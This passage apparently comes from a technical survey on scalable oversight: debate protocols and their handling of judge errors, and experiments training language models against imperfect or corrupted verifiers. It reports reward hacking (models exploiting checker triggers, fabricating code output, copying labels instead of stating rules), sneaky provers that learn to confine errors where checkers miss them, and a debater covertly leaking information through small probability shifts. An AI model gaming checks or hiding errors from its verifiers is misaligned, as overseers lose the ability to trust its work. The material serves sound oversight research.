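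3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. A random draw picks one combination, and a rule fixed in advance turns it into a provisional verdict on the claim (1 for true, 0 for false).
4. If Alice said "too low", she receives the verdict minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she receives the reverse, and if she said "about right", nothing. The protocol divides this payment by ρ^k, where k is d at the top level and falls by one at each level.
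5. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it. At the bottom, the judge's verdict replaces the provisional one, and Alice receives the payment undivided.

Whatever Alice receives, Bob loses. Alice's rewards come from inconsistencies between Bob's successive estimates, or between his last estimate and the judge's verdict.

Suppose Alice offers 10 subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true, which is consistent with his view that the whole claim is false. If Alice takes one subclaim to the judge and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, so on average she gains nothing.

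The protocol also has to protect an honest Alice from a dishonest Bob, which requires a stable argument. Suppose each subclaim's truth value is wrong with probability at most ε, with any dependence between the errors. A step in the argument is ρ-stable if its verdict is then wrong with probability at most ρε. For example, suppose a conclusion depends on what most of 99 studies found, and 66 support it. At least 17 of the 66 must be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 66/17, or just under 4. If a conclusion needs all 10 of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 10.

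A debate with one level shows how stability helps. Suppose the true answer is "yes" and Bob's opening probability is too low by e. This saves him e/ρ² in step 1. Let ε be his largest error on any subclaim. The provisional verdict is then wrong with probability at most ρε, so Alice earns at least (e − ρε)/ρ in step 4. She takes the subclaim with the largest error to the judge and earns ε. Bob's dishonesty therefore increases her total by at least

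(e − ρε)/ρ + ε − e/ρ² = e/ρ − e/ρ²

which is positive whenever ρ is greater than 1. The ε terms cancel, so Bob cannot escape by spreading his error thinly over the subclaims. With more levels, the same cancellation happens at each one, and an honest Alice earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average.

If Alice is dishonest, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average payoff at or below 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error term. This holds even if her arguments are unstable or obfuscated. Alice is therefore nearly always right in a leader-follower equilibrium where she commits first. For a chosen δ, she answers more than 1 − 5δ of the questions correctly if two conditions each hold on all but a share δ/ρ^(d+1) of the questions: she can solve all the subclaims, and the arguments are stable. The protocol rejects true claims that have only unstable arguments,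 in order to avoid accepting false ones.

The theorem establishes that a suitable Bob exists, but not that training finds him. The proof starts with a Bob who gives every combination of answers the same probability. Whenever Alice could distinguish his estimates from the truth, a gradient step adjusts them. The number of adjustments is limited, so Bob is not much larger than Alice if there are few subclaims. (His size includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.) But every adjustment uses the true answers, and computing those would take exponential time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can run this procedure.

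In practice, Bob would have to learn from payoffs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating him several times for each update of Alice to keep him close to a best response. They also suggest that developers can use Alice's average payoff to tell whether training has succeeded. This works only if Bob is well trained, because a dishonest Alice can earn a high payoff against a weak Bob.

### A strategy Bob can calculate

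*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives Bob an explicit strategy for the same class of problems. Alice states which of her subclaims are true. Bob then solves an optimisation problem, a linear program, to find how sensitive her conclusion is to errors. If the sensitivity is above ρ, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same solution. If Alice's claim is false, he picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ, so after d levels the judge sees a false step with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

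In the example of the 99 studies, if Alice says that 66 support a false conclusion, at least 17 of those 66 statements are false, so checking one of them at random has more than a 25% chance of exposing a false statement. If she says that only 50 support it, a single false statement could decide the majority, so the sensitivity is 50 and Bob can object.

The difference grows quickly with depth. Suppose each claim depends on a majority of three subclaims, and Alice says that all three are true. If the claim is false, at least two of them are false, so ρ is 1.5. With 20 levels there are about 3.5 billion final steps, but on average Bob catches a lie in at least one of every 3,300 or so debates. If each claim instead required all three subclaims to be true, Bob might catch a lie in only one debate in 3.5 billion.

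Bob does not need to know which subclaims are false, and honest play is the best choice for each debater whatever the other does. The guarantee holds for every individual question, whereas the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average over questions. Li and colleagues prove that any protocol that gets information about human judgement only through queries to the judge needs on the order of ρ^d judgements, so no protocol of this kind can check delicate arguments with few judgements.

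### Random and systematic errors by the judge

All these theorems define truth for the small steps as whatever the judge decides. This does little harm if the judge's errors are independent. If a judge errs independently 20% of the time, the majority of 25 answers to the same question is wrong only about 0.04% of the time. A debate brings so few steps to the judge that repeating each question can be practical.

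Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras extend their 2023 protocol to judges whose answers vary. Alice states the probability that a person would accept each step. If Bob disputes a probability, the judge's side collects many answers and compares their average with Alice's number. The protocol covers computations that are K-Lipschitz, meaning that if every answer's probability changes by at most some amount, the probability of the final output changes by less than K times that amount. An honest Alice then wins with a probability of at least 3/5 when her claim is true, and a false claim wins with a probability of at most 2/5 if Bob is honest. By Hoeffding's inequality, the majority result of 231 debates is wrong less than 1% of the time. The number of human answers is constant for a given K. Even for K = 1, the protocol's formula requires about 20 million for a disputed step, although constants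 in such proofs are often much larger than necessary.

Here too, whatever people answer on average counts as the truth. If 60% of people share a misconception about a step, taking a majority vote among 25 people raises the error rate from 60% to about 85%. Irving and colleagues suggest majority votes as one remedy for belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. But a vote helps only on questions that most judges get right.

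A debater can also steer towards systematic errors. Stability raises the number of errors that a liar needs, but not always enough to stop the lie from succeeding. In the 20-level example, a false claim at the top requires two false subclaims at every split. That makes 2²⁰ false final steps, about a million out of 3.5 billion. If the judge wrongly accepts exactly those steps, Bob never catches the lie, even though the judge is right about 99.97% of the steps. A dishonest Bob can also beat an honest Alice by ignoring the prescribed probabilities and going straight to a true step that the judge wrongly rejects.

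Errors often share a cause, which makes a million errors in the right places more likely than it may sound. One misunderstanding of statistics could lead a judge to accept all 17 flawed studies needed to overturn a majority. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation concentrates an AI system's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. The paper's forum version adds that debate may fail because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence.

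*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out what a developer would have to show. According to the paper, random errors should average out over training, so the developer has to limit two systematic errors: the difference between human judgements and reality, and the difference between those judgements and the model that imitates them in training. How low these errors must be is an open question. The imitating model also makes random errors harder to separate from systematic ones, because if random mistakes in its training data teach it a wrong answer, it may repeat that answer every time a debater asks.

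### Proposals for systematic error

The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate left open whether a protocol could work if the judge is wrong about a limited set of questions. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a rule for a judge who is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, when nobody knows which. Bob may choose any set of questions up to that fraction and replace the judge's answers with his own. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that works no matter which questions, up to a fraction ε, the judge gets wrong.

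Irving points out that the fraction depends on how one samples the questions. A judge may be wrong on one in 1,000 of the questions that people normally meet, while trained debaters ask strange questions that almost all belong to that one in 1,000. Measuring ε on the debaters' own questions avoids this mismatch, but one must then also assume that the judge is rarely wrong on those questions.

Bob's set of questions is also too large to write out in full. Irving's solution is to save a copy of Bob before the debate and ask the copy, separately for each question, whether to replace the answer. Sampling questions shows whether the copy replaces answers too often. However, the copy must work out in advance which answers will matter, and this could be very hard.

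In the discussion below *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Wei Dai asked how anyone could set ε by experiment when many questions have no known right answer. One reply was to put more resources into a sample of questions, for example by giving teams of experts more time, and compare the results. Another was to raise ε until the system stops being useful and then reduce it slightly. The second method finds the largest margin for error at which the system is still useful, but that margin may be smaller than the judge's actual error.

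In another objection from the discussion, the judge is an oracle that knows whether any given program halts. If the debate is about one program, Bob can replace every answer that bears on it, because those answers are a tiny fraction of all possible ones. Alice can then win only if she can prove her claim without the oracle. Letting Bob replace even a small fraction of all answers can therefore remove all the useful evidence about one question.

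Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate requires two equally able models, one of which tells the truth. The protocols in their paper, *How to Avoid Debate*, instead use a single prover and spot checks by the verifier. They work if changing a small fraction ε of the human answers leaves the result the same. In a version secure against polynomial-time provers, the verifier checks on the order of 1/ε answers. The computation is fixed in advance, so the prover has less freedom than a debater to choose questions that suit it.

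The verifier still treats the human answers in its spot checks as correct, so the same margin has to cover both the prover's lies and the judge's errors. Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest making computations more robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people, but neither method corrects for a misconception that most people share.

A judge who reaches the right verdict may still be misled about something else. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study this in the 2023 protocol for judges whose answers vary. That protocol tolerates small errors in Alice's stated probabilities (up to 1/600 when K = 1), so she can shift many of them slightly in one direction and still win. These shifts can carry information about a hypothesis other than the one being debated. The amount of information grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and doubling the size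 of the shifts roughly quadruples it until nothing is left to reveal. Holland and colleagues add a check for persistent shifts over a sliding window of rounds. The check narrows the range of shifts that Alice can make undetected, but it gives the verifier more work and does not stop her from passing information in other ways.

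## Controlled experiments with a fixed checker that makes known errors

Ordinary reinforcement learning from an automatic verifier lacks the rules that limit the harm a mistaken judge can do in debate protocols, and the update makes whatever the checker accepts more likely. To study the effect on a learner, experimenters take a task with a reliable checker, corrupt its verdicts in a known way, train on the corrupted verdicts and measure success with the reliable ones. Many of these experiments bear on Rad and colleagues' prediction that the sign of J determines whether the learner improves.

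### The equation for the share of wrong answers

For a single prompt, let p be the probability that the policy answers wrongly, a the checker's false-accept rate, and b its false-reject rate. Then J = 1 − a − b. The prediction follows in four steps.

1. The checker accepts a correct answer with probability 1 − b and a wrong one with probability a. The average reward is therefore q = (1 − b) − Jp, and its standard deviation is σ(p) = √(q(1 − q)).
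2. Group normalisation subtracts q from each reward and divides by σ. On average, a correct answer gets a weight of Jp/σ and a wrong one gets −J(1 − p)/σ, so the two differ by J/σ.
3. Let z be the log-odds of a wrong answer, so that p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). An update raises the log-probability of each sampled answer in proportion to its weight. Averaged over the samples, this changes z at a rate of −ηp(1 − p)J/σ, where η is the learning rate.
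4. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, which gives:

dp/dt = −ηJp²(1 − p)² / σ(p)

Everything on the right except J is positive when p is strictly between 0 and 1, so the share of wrong answers, p, falls toward 0 if J is positive and rises toward 1 if J is negative. If J is zero, p changes only through random variation in sampling. A policy that never answers correctly (p = 1) stays there even with a perfect checker, because the update has no correct answer to reinforce.

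Now take a checker with a false-accept rate of 0.2 and a false-reject rate of 0.3, so J = 0.5. Rad and colleagues say that it needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one. That is right while about half of the answers are wrong, but the checker falls further behind as the policy improves. Integrating the equation from p = 0.5 gives these training times, in units of 1/η:

| Wrong answers fall from 50% to | Perfect checker | Checker with J = 0.5 | Ratio |
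|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 13 | 2.4 |
| 1% | 20 | 101 | 5.1 |
| 0.1% | 63 | 931 | 15 |

The division by σ causes this. A perfect checker accepts nearly everything once the policy is good, so σ shrinks towards zero and dividing by it amplifies the few contrasts that remain. A checker that rejects 30% of correct answers keeps σ near 0.46, so this amplification doesn't occur. Late in training, the policy's wrong answers decline as 0.92/(ηt) with this checker, compared with 4/(ηt)² with a perfect one. False accepts alone would slow this late decline much less. With J = 0.5 and no false rejects, it takes only about 1.4 times as many steps as with a perfect checker.

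### The test on programming problems

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model. They trained it on 10,239 Python problems while flipping unit-test verdicts at random, and measured its success on 594 other problems with unflipped verdicts. They ran each setting five times, with 1,410 updates per run. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the problems on the first attempt.

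| J | False-accept rate | False-reject rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The direction of change fits the sign of J. The noisy runs were still behind the clean one when training stopped, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would eventually have caught up, and Rad and colleagues leave this open.

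In the two runs with J = 0.3, false accepts did more harm than false rejects, although the late-time formulas suggest the opposite. The equation can explain this. When 87% of the policy's answers were wrong, as they were here, σ is 0.44 with only false accepts and 0.19 with only false rejects, so the run with only false rejects should improve more than twice as fast. The advantage reverses once fewer than half of the answers are wrong. Which type of error is worse therefore depends on how good the learner already is, even when every error is random.

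The claim that noise affects only the speed also depends on the absence of a KL penalty, which Rad and colleagues switched off. Many developers add this penalty to discourage the policy from moving far from its starting point. In the equation, the policy then settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull of the penalty. A smaller J weakens the pull of the reward, so noise lowers the final accuracy however long training lasts.

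### Planting errors in an arithmetic checker

Random flips are the kind of error a learner can exploit least. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared them with systematic errors. They trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, a task for which an exact checker is trivial to write. Each model trained for 500 updates on fresh problems, with four answers to each problem. The table gives the percentage of correct first attempts on new problems.

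| Planted error | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common way of setting out formulas | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
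| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, as the J model predicts, though OLMo was still well behind when the checker randomly rejected half of its correct answers. Systematic false accepts did more harm than random errors.

All four runs with the "within 10%" and "Certainly" rules levelled off well below the clean result, and both runs with the "python" rule collapsed. The pattern held across three random seeds, with two other training algorithms, and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter model.

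Even the plateaus slightly overstate the benefit of training. Sampling answers less randomly raises the untrained Qwen model's score from 20.6% to 53.3%, so much of the rise to 64.3% may not have required any new skill.

Systematic false rejects did surprisingly little damage. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer in English, so its false-reject rate began close to 1. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to write text that the language detector misclassified, and both then improved at arithmetic. A false reject pushes the learner away from whatever triggers it, and the learner recovers if it can find a correct answer that avoids the trigger. The learner makes no progress in a domain where the checker rejects every correct answer.

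### Why one word capped accuracy and another destroyed it

The "python" rule never rejects a correct answer, so J cannot fall below zero and, according to the equation, accuracy should not fall. But the equation assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass.

A checker with fixed errors is a perfect checker for a different target, the set of answers it accepts. Rad and colleagues prove that with a perfect checker and several correct answers to a prompt, the answer that starts out most likely ends up with all the probability, because the policy samples it most often and so reinforces it most. The proof also applies when some of the accepted answers are wrong but always pass. In the threshold example, the five passing thresholds began with equal probabilities and kept equal shares. If threshold 4 had started slightly ahead, it would eventually have displaced threshold 5, and the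 true success rate would have fallen to zero. Under random errors, the probability left on wrong answers in the equations spreads evenly among them as it shrinks, so no wrong answer can become dominant.

A language model's behavior on one prompt also carries over to others, and Egashira and colleagues found that different trigger words came with different behavior. The "Certainly" model put the word before ordinary, mostly correct working, while the "python" model wrote code it could not run and then fabricated its output.

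They measure this difference by a trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average weight a perfect checker would give to the answers containing the trigger. In a group of four answers with one correct, the weights are +1.73 for the correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one, as before. A trigger that appears in the correct answer and one wrong answer therefore has a conditional advantage of about +0.58. If it appears only in wrong answers, the value is −0.58.

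To test the idea, they picked about 60 three-word phrases that the untrained OLMo model already used, and trained one model for each phrase with a checker that accepted any answer containing it. Four of the results show the pattern:

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | True success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
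| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct working until nearly every answer contained them. All answers then passed, so the checker's rewards no longer provided a training signal. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, because training reinforced a habit that produced wrong answers. Rare phrases with a negative advantage tended to disappear, because correct answers earned rewards without them. The experiment used one run per phrase on a single task, so these results show only a tendency.

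The outcome also depends on the learner. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the rule that made learning collapse in the other two models had no effect on it. How often the checker makes the error matters too. When it accepted "python" answers 80% of the time, learning was very slow but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the models did not exploit the error.

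### A false-accept rate that rises during training

A false-accept rate is an average over the wrong answers the learner currently gives. Suppose 10% of them are near misses that the checker always accepts, and it always rejects the rest. The false-accept rate is 0.1 and, without false rejects, J is 0.9. Training removes the wrong answers that the checker rejects. Once near misses make up 95% of the wrong answers, the false-accept rate is 0.95 and J is 0.05, although the checker has not changed.

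When Egashira and colleagues used the rule that accepted approximate answers, the false-accept rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every answer then passed, and learning stalled. Rad and colleagues' equation allows J to change over time, but if J changes, its value measured before training no longer predicts the outcome.

Such a measurement can even rank two checkers in the wrong order. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of approximate answers that a checker accepted, by allowing only those above the right answer or only those below it. The new checker accepted strictly fewer wrong answers but led to worse results, especially for OLMo. They suggest the one-sided rule taught the models to overestimate or underestimate.

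Using a perfect checker for one in every ten updates was enough to turn the plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required it for one in every two. In most cases the models kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working. The faulty checker then accepted everything they produced, so they learned only from the updates that used the perfect checker.

### Rule-based and model-based graders

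The errors planted in these experiments are simpler than those real checkers make. In mathematics, a rule-based grader extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference, while a model-based grader uses a language model to judge whether the two agree. Gupta and Joshi report a comparison on a standard set of 500 problems, in which the rule-based grader rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. The model-based grader rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. J, the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, is therefore about 0.90 for the rule-based grader and 0.50 for the model-based one. Rule-based graders do worse when answers vary more in form, and on general science questions they recognised only 35% to 58% of correct answers.

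The difference in J understates the difference in risk, because a learner can often find and reproduce a model-based grader's false accepts. In an experiment by Yuzhen Huang and colleagues, described in the survey, a fine-tuned grader's score diverged from true performance near step 450. A grader that only classified answers, without writing out a judgement, was not exploited in the same way. With another grader, 94% of the learner's outputs became the same stock phrase. In a third case, ten runs differed only in their random seed and five of them collapsed, mostly into empty answers, so one successful run is weak evidence that a grader is safe.

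In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained policies against a fixed reward model, a network that scores answers, and treated a larger reward model's scores as the true ones. The true score rose, peaked and then fell, while the fixed model's score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the true score with d(α − β ln d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and α and β are constants. This curve peaks whenever β is positive, so on this fit the true score eventually falls if the policy keeps moving away from its starting point.

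Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, saw something similar when they used language models as graders to predict whether a program would pass its tests. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and scored it by running the tests on 90 others. The peak score was 0.900 after training with the real tests, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter grader and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter grader. In the run with the small grader, the true score peaked early and fell to 0.652 while the grader's own score rose. Both graders recognised more than 90% of correct outputs, so a low false-reject rate was not enough to prevent this decline. They did only one training run with each grader and did not establish how the learner gained its extra reward.

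### Incomplete tests and a checker that reads only labels

Not every natural false accept leads to exploitation. The programming tests in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* had gaps that let some wrong programs through. According to Gupta and Joshi, these gaps raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed performance on new problems by only 0.20. The undeserved reward did not grow over 800 updates, probably because the gaps differed from task to task, so what worked on one problem rarely helped on the next.

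*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies a logic checker with the same gap in every task. The model sees descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and must state a general rule that separates them, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker tests only whether the answer labels each listed train correctly, so an answer can pass by reproducing the labels without stating any rule.

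Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 updates, one with this checker and the other with a stricter one that first renamed every train and car. Renaming breaks answers that list labels instead of stating a real rule. For the copy trained with the weaker checker, scores from both checkers rose together until about step 250. The stricter checker's score then levelled off while the weaker checker's score kept climbing, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. For the copy trained with the stricter checker, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

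Because of the late start, a short trial can be misleading. If the run had stopped at step 200, the weaker checker would have looked sound. Released models show a similar pattern. Olmo-3 32B gave no such answers on 1,000 puzzles, while Olmo-3.1 32B, which had more reinforcement learning, gave 13.

### Does a checker get worse as the learner improves?

The experiments with planted errors show that a checker's false-accept rate can rise during training. The evidence that this happens with natural checkers is less direct. The verifier mentioned earlier missed far more wrong answers from a stronger generator, but it judged fixed sets of outputs, not a policy in training. It also rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. Gupta and Joshi therefore treat the decline in reliability as a hypothesis for checkers that have a reference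 answer.

They do cite measurements made during training for other kinds of checker. In one study, a weak language model graded medical answers against a list of criteria. The share of the policy's newly credited criteria that the grader had credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong grader. In another study, a model that scored individual reasoning steps became less accurate as the policy trained.

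Some apparent declines have a simpler explanation, because a collapsing policy can make an unchanged checker look worse. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, depends on the learner as well as the checker. A checker with a false-accept rate of 0.2 and a false-reject rate of 0.3 has a precision of 78% when half of the answers are correct, but 28% when a tenth are. Plesner and colleagues warn of this problem with their own two graders, which they never compared on the same outputs.

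### Forty per cent flipped rewards, and collapse

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reported the best-known case of tolerance to verifier errors in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics problems and reversed the verdicts on a random 40% of the questions. The model's accuracy rose from 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when no verdicts were reversed. Training failed when they reversed the verdicts on 50% of the questions.

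These results fit the J model, since J is 0.2 in the first case and zero in the second. Plesner and colleagues show that reversing a whole group of answers leaves a usable signal because it changes only the sign of each weight in the group. If the probability of a reversal is f, the average weight is 1 − 2f times its value without reversals, so it still has the correct sign at f = 0.4. In their programming experiments, reversal rates of up to 20% lowered performance by less than one point on average, although the data were also compatible with a loss of nearly three points. Performance dropped substantially at 40%.

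Errors in single answers did more harm than reversals of whole groups, even at the same J. With 10% noise, Qwen3 8B peaked at 0.891 when whole groups flipped and at 0.864 when answers flipped separately. If all eight answers in a group are correct, they get equal rewards whether the checker accepts them all or wrongly rejects them all, and the update does nothing. But if the checker wrongly rejects only one, that answer gets a weight of −2.65 and the others get +0.38, even though all eight are correct. Lv and colleagues expected separate flips to matter less, so the two papers disagree. Most of the comparisons rest on one or two runs.

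The flips in all these experiments have no pattern that the learner could use, but wrong answer keys can have one. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Zhu and Kang in which the keys contained the model's own typical mistakes. Accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys and by 9.8 points when all were wrong. On a prompt with a wrong key, the checker rejects the right answer and accepts a mistake the model already tends to make, so J is negative for that prompt even if its average over all prompts is positive.

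Lv and colleagues' other main experiment suggests that their task needed little information about correctness. They rewarded the model only for using phrases such as "first, I need to", and never checked its answers. Accuracy still reached 70.21%, which they take as a sign that training mostly draws out abilities the model already has. Accuracy then declined because the model kept reasoning until it ran out of space to answer. In the same paper, then, training tolerated heavy random noise but collapsed under a reward that the model could satisfy without being right.

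Other models are more sensitive to flipped rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of rewards flipped, which still leaves J at 0.4. In another study in their survey, random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study used a KL penalty, under which Rad and colleagues' equation predicts a permanent loss, and left out a common limit on the size of updates.

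Qwen models can improve even when J is zero. Random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on the 500-problem benchmark, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, but did little for Llama. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some suspect the model had seen the benchmark before, because it could complete 54.6% of the problems when given the first 60% of each, while a Llama model could complete only 3.8%. Of the 46 surveyed studies that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model.

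## Controlled experiments in which the verifier is trained alongside the learner

A fixed verifier keeps making the same errors, however often the learner exploits them. If the verifier is trained too, it can learn to reject the answers that fooled it, but retraining requires labels and can create new errors. Experiments that train both differ most in the source of these labels, which ranges from known answers to the model's own verdicts on its work.

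### Checkability training

Kirchner and colleagues tested their prover-verifier game on grade-school math problems with known answers. The prover and verifier were both language models from the GPT-4 family, and the verifier was usually far smaller. They call the procedure checkability training, and each round has two phases.

1. The verifier starts from its original weights and learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones. Its training solutions come from the base prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions from each.
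2. The prover also starts from its original weights and trains by reinforcement learning against the new verifier, which now stays fixed. A prompt gives the prover either the helpful or the sneaky role.

The two players train on different problems, and only the mixture of solutions carries over from one round to the next. The mixture serves as the counterexample store does in CEGIS, since it holds the wrong solutions that fooled earlier verifiers. It is weaker than that store because gradient descent only makes the verifier more likely to reject these solutions, whereas a CEGIS learner must fit every stored counterexample.

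The reward that worked best breaks one of the theorem's conditions. The procedure shifts the verifier's scores for a batch of solutions to the same problem so that they average zero. A solution with an above-average score earns that shifted score if its correctness suits the prover's role, and the negative of it otherwise. Every other solution earns −1. In the helpful role, a correct solution with a shifted score of −0.1 earns −1, while a wrong one with a shifted score of 0.5 earns −0.5. The theorem requires the correct solution to earn more, but rewarding solutions first for being convincing helped training in practice.

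A second reward, which broadly follows the theorem, did not steadily make the verifier more robust. It gives the prover the verifier's score for solutions that suit its role and −2 for all others. The number of training steps that the sneaky prover needed to fool the verifier fell from round 1 to round 3 and rose only from round 5. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could do well by recognising the sneaky style without learning much about correctness. To test this, they trained a very small network to tell the two roles apart. Under the first reward, it succeeded almost perfectly by the end of the first round but did no better than chance in the last. Under the second, the roles remained easy to distinguish throughout. They add that the second reward might have worked with better settings or more rounds.

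### How hard the trained verifiers were to fool

In the main run, the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Each round stopped when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones, so every round ended with the verifier fooled. There was still progress, because fooling the verifier took more steps each round.

Some of that rise could have come from the helpful and sneaky provers sharing weights. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained separate attackers against the verifiers from five rounds, using three different rewards and up to 8,000 steps. These attackers also took longer to succeed against verifiers from later rounds, and larger verifiers were harder to fool:

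| Verifier's compute relative to the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Training was unstable, and the provers were weak and hard to follow |
| 1/1,000 | Two of the three attacks kept finding exploits until round 4 |
| 1/100 | No attack succeeded within 8,000 steps after round 0 |
| Equal | The verifier did not become more robust, and the provers were accurate but hard to follow |

With the smallest verifier, one solution to a problem about a father's age opened with a long string of phrases about "useful notations" and ended with an answer in dollars. That verifier may have been too weak to check solutions at all. With a verifier as large as the prover, training may have failed because a sneaky prover with similar abilities could more easily predict the verifier's mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues offer both explanations tentatively, since poorly chosen training settings could also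 have caused the failures.

These results show that exploitation became more expensive, which is weaker than the theorem's requirement that no wrong solution passes.

The errors that still got past the verifier became harder to spot. In round 1, a wrong solution with a high score included speculation about why the boy in the problem was selling lemonade. By round 3, another correctly added three areas to get 1,150 square feet, but gave the result of dividing by 400 as 3.25 gallons of paint instead of 2.875, so its answer was four gallons when three were enough. When GPT-4 rated small portions of the sneaky solutions, the average rating rose over the rounds but the lowest rating within each solution stayed very low, because the provers had learned to confine the error to one place.

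### Human checking and the cost in accuracy

The small verifier was meant to stand in for a person. Kirchner and colleagues asked 75 people to judge solutions within 45 seconds each and collected 15,983 judgements, after excluding four people who did no better than chance. Over the rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the untrained prover's, and far more of them were correct.

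A prover trained only for correct answers was even more accurate than the checkable prover. Kim and Lee put their accuracies at about 80% and 60%, respectively. But people judged its solutions more slowly and less accurately than the untrained prover's. It began solving each problem in several ways, and its text later became largely unintelligible. Part of the difference in accuracy may depend on when training stops, because an earlier version of the prover trained only for correctness would have been less accurate but easier to read.

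The human test left out every problem on which a prover's sampled solutions were all correct or all wrong, about a third of the problems in each round. It therefore covers problems of moderate difficulty for the prover and provides little evidence about problems the prover always gets wrong.

Sneaky solutions may also have become harder for people to detect, but the evidence for this is weaker. It comes from a pilot study in which ten people judged the rounds in order over a month. Practice could have raised their accuracy in later rounds and fatigue could have lowered it, so the solutions may not be the only cause of the decline in accuracy.

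### Retraining a reward model

Developers who train models on human feedback often retrain the reward model between rounds to try to stop the fall in true performance that Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw with a fixed reward model. Kirchner and colleagues ran a version of this with known answers instead of human feedback. They dropped the two roles and rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score. In each round, the prover trained until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct. The next verifier trained on correct and wrong solutions from every stage of that decline.

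The collapse generally took longer to occur in later rounds. Verifiers with 0.3% to 1% of the prover's compute benefited most, and eventually no collapse occurred within 8,000 steps. Smaller verifiers and one the same size as the prover gained less, and for one size some later rounds were worse than earlier ones. Robustness did not always extend to other attacks. Provers trained with the two role-based rewards sometimes fooled a later verifier faster than an earlier one. People did not get better at judging the solutions, although that result comes from the same flawed pilot study.

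Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied the question directly in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using simulated human preferences. Overoptimisation tended to shrink over successive rounds, but so did the gains in performance. Restarting the policy from its original weights each round was robust, while policies that continued from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. Kirchner and colleagues also restarted the prover in every round, so their results do not show what happens when flaws learned in one round carry over to the next.

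Both studies retrain on labels that the policy cannot influence. If human raters or a judging model share the reward model's blind spot, the new labels repeat the error, and more rounds of retraining will not remove it.

### Smaller prover-verifier experiments

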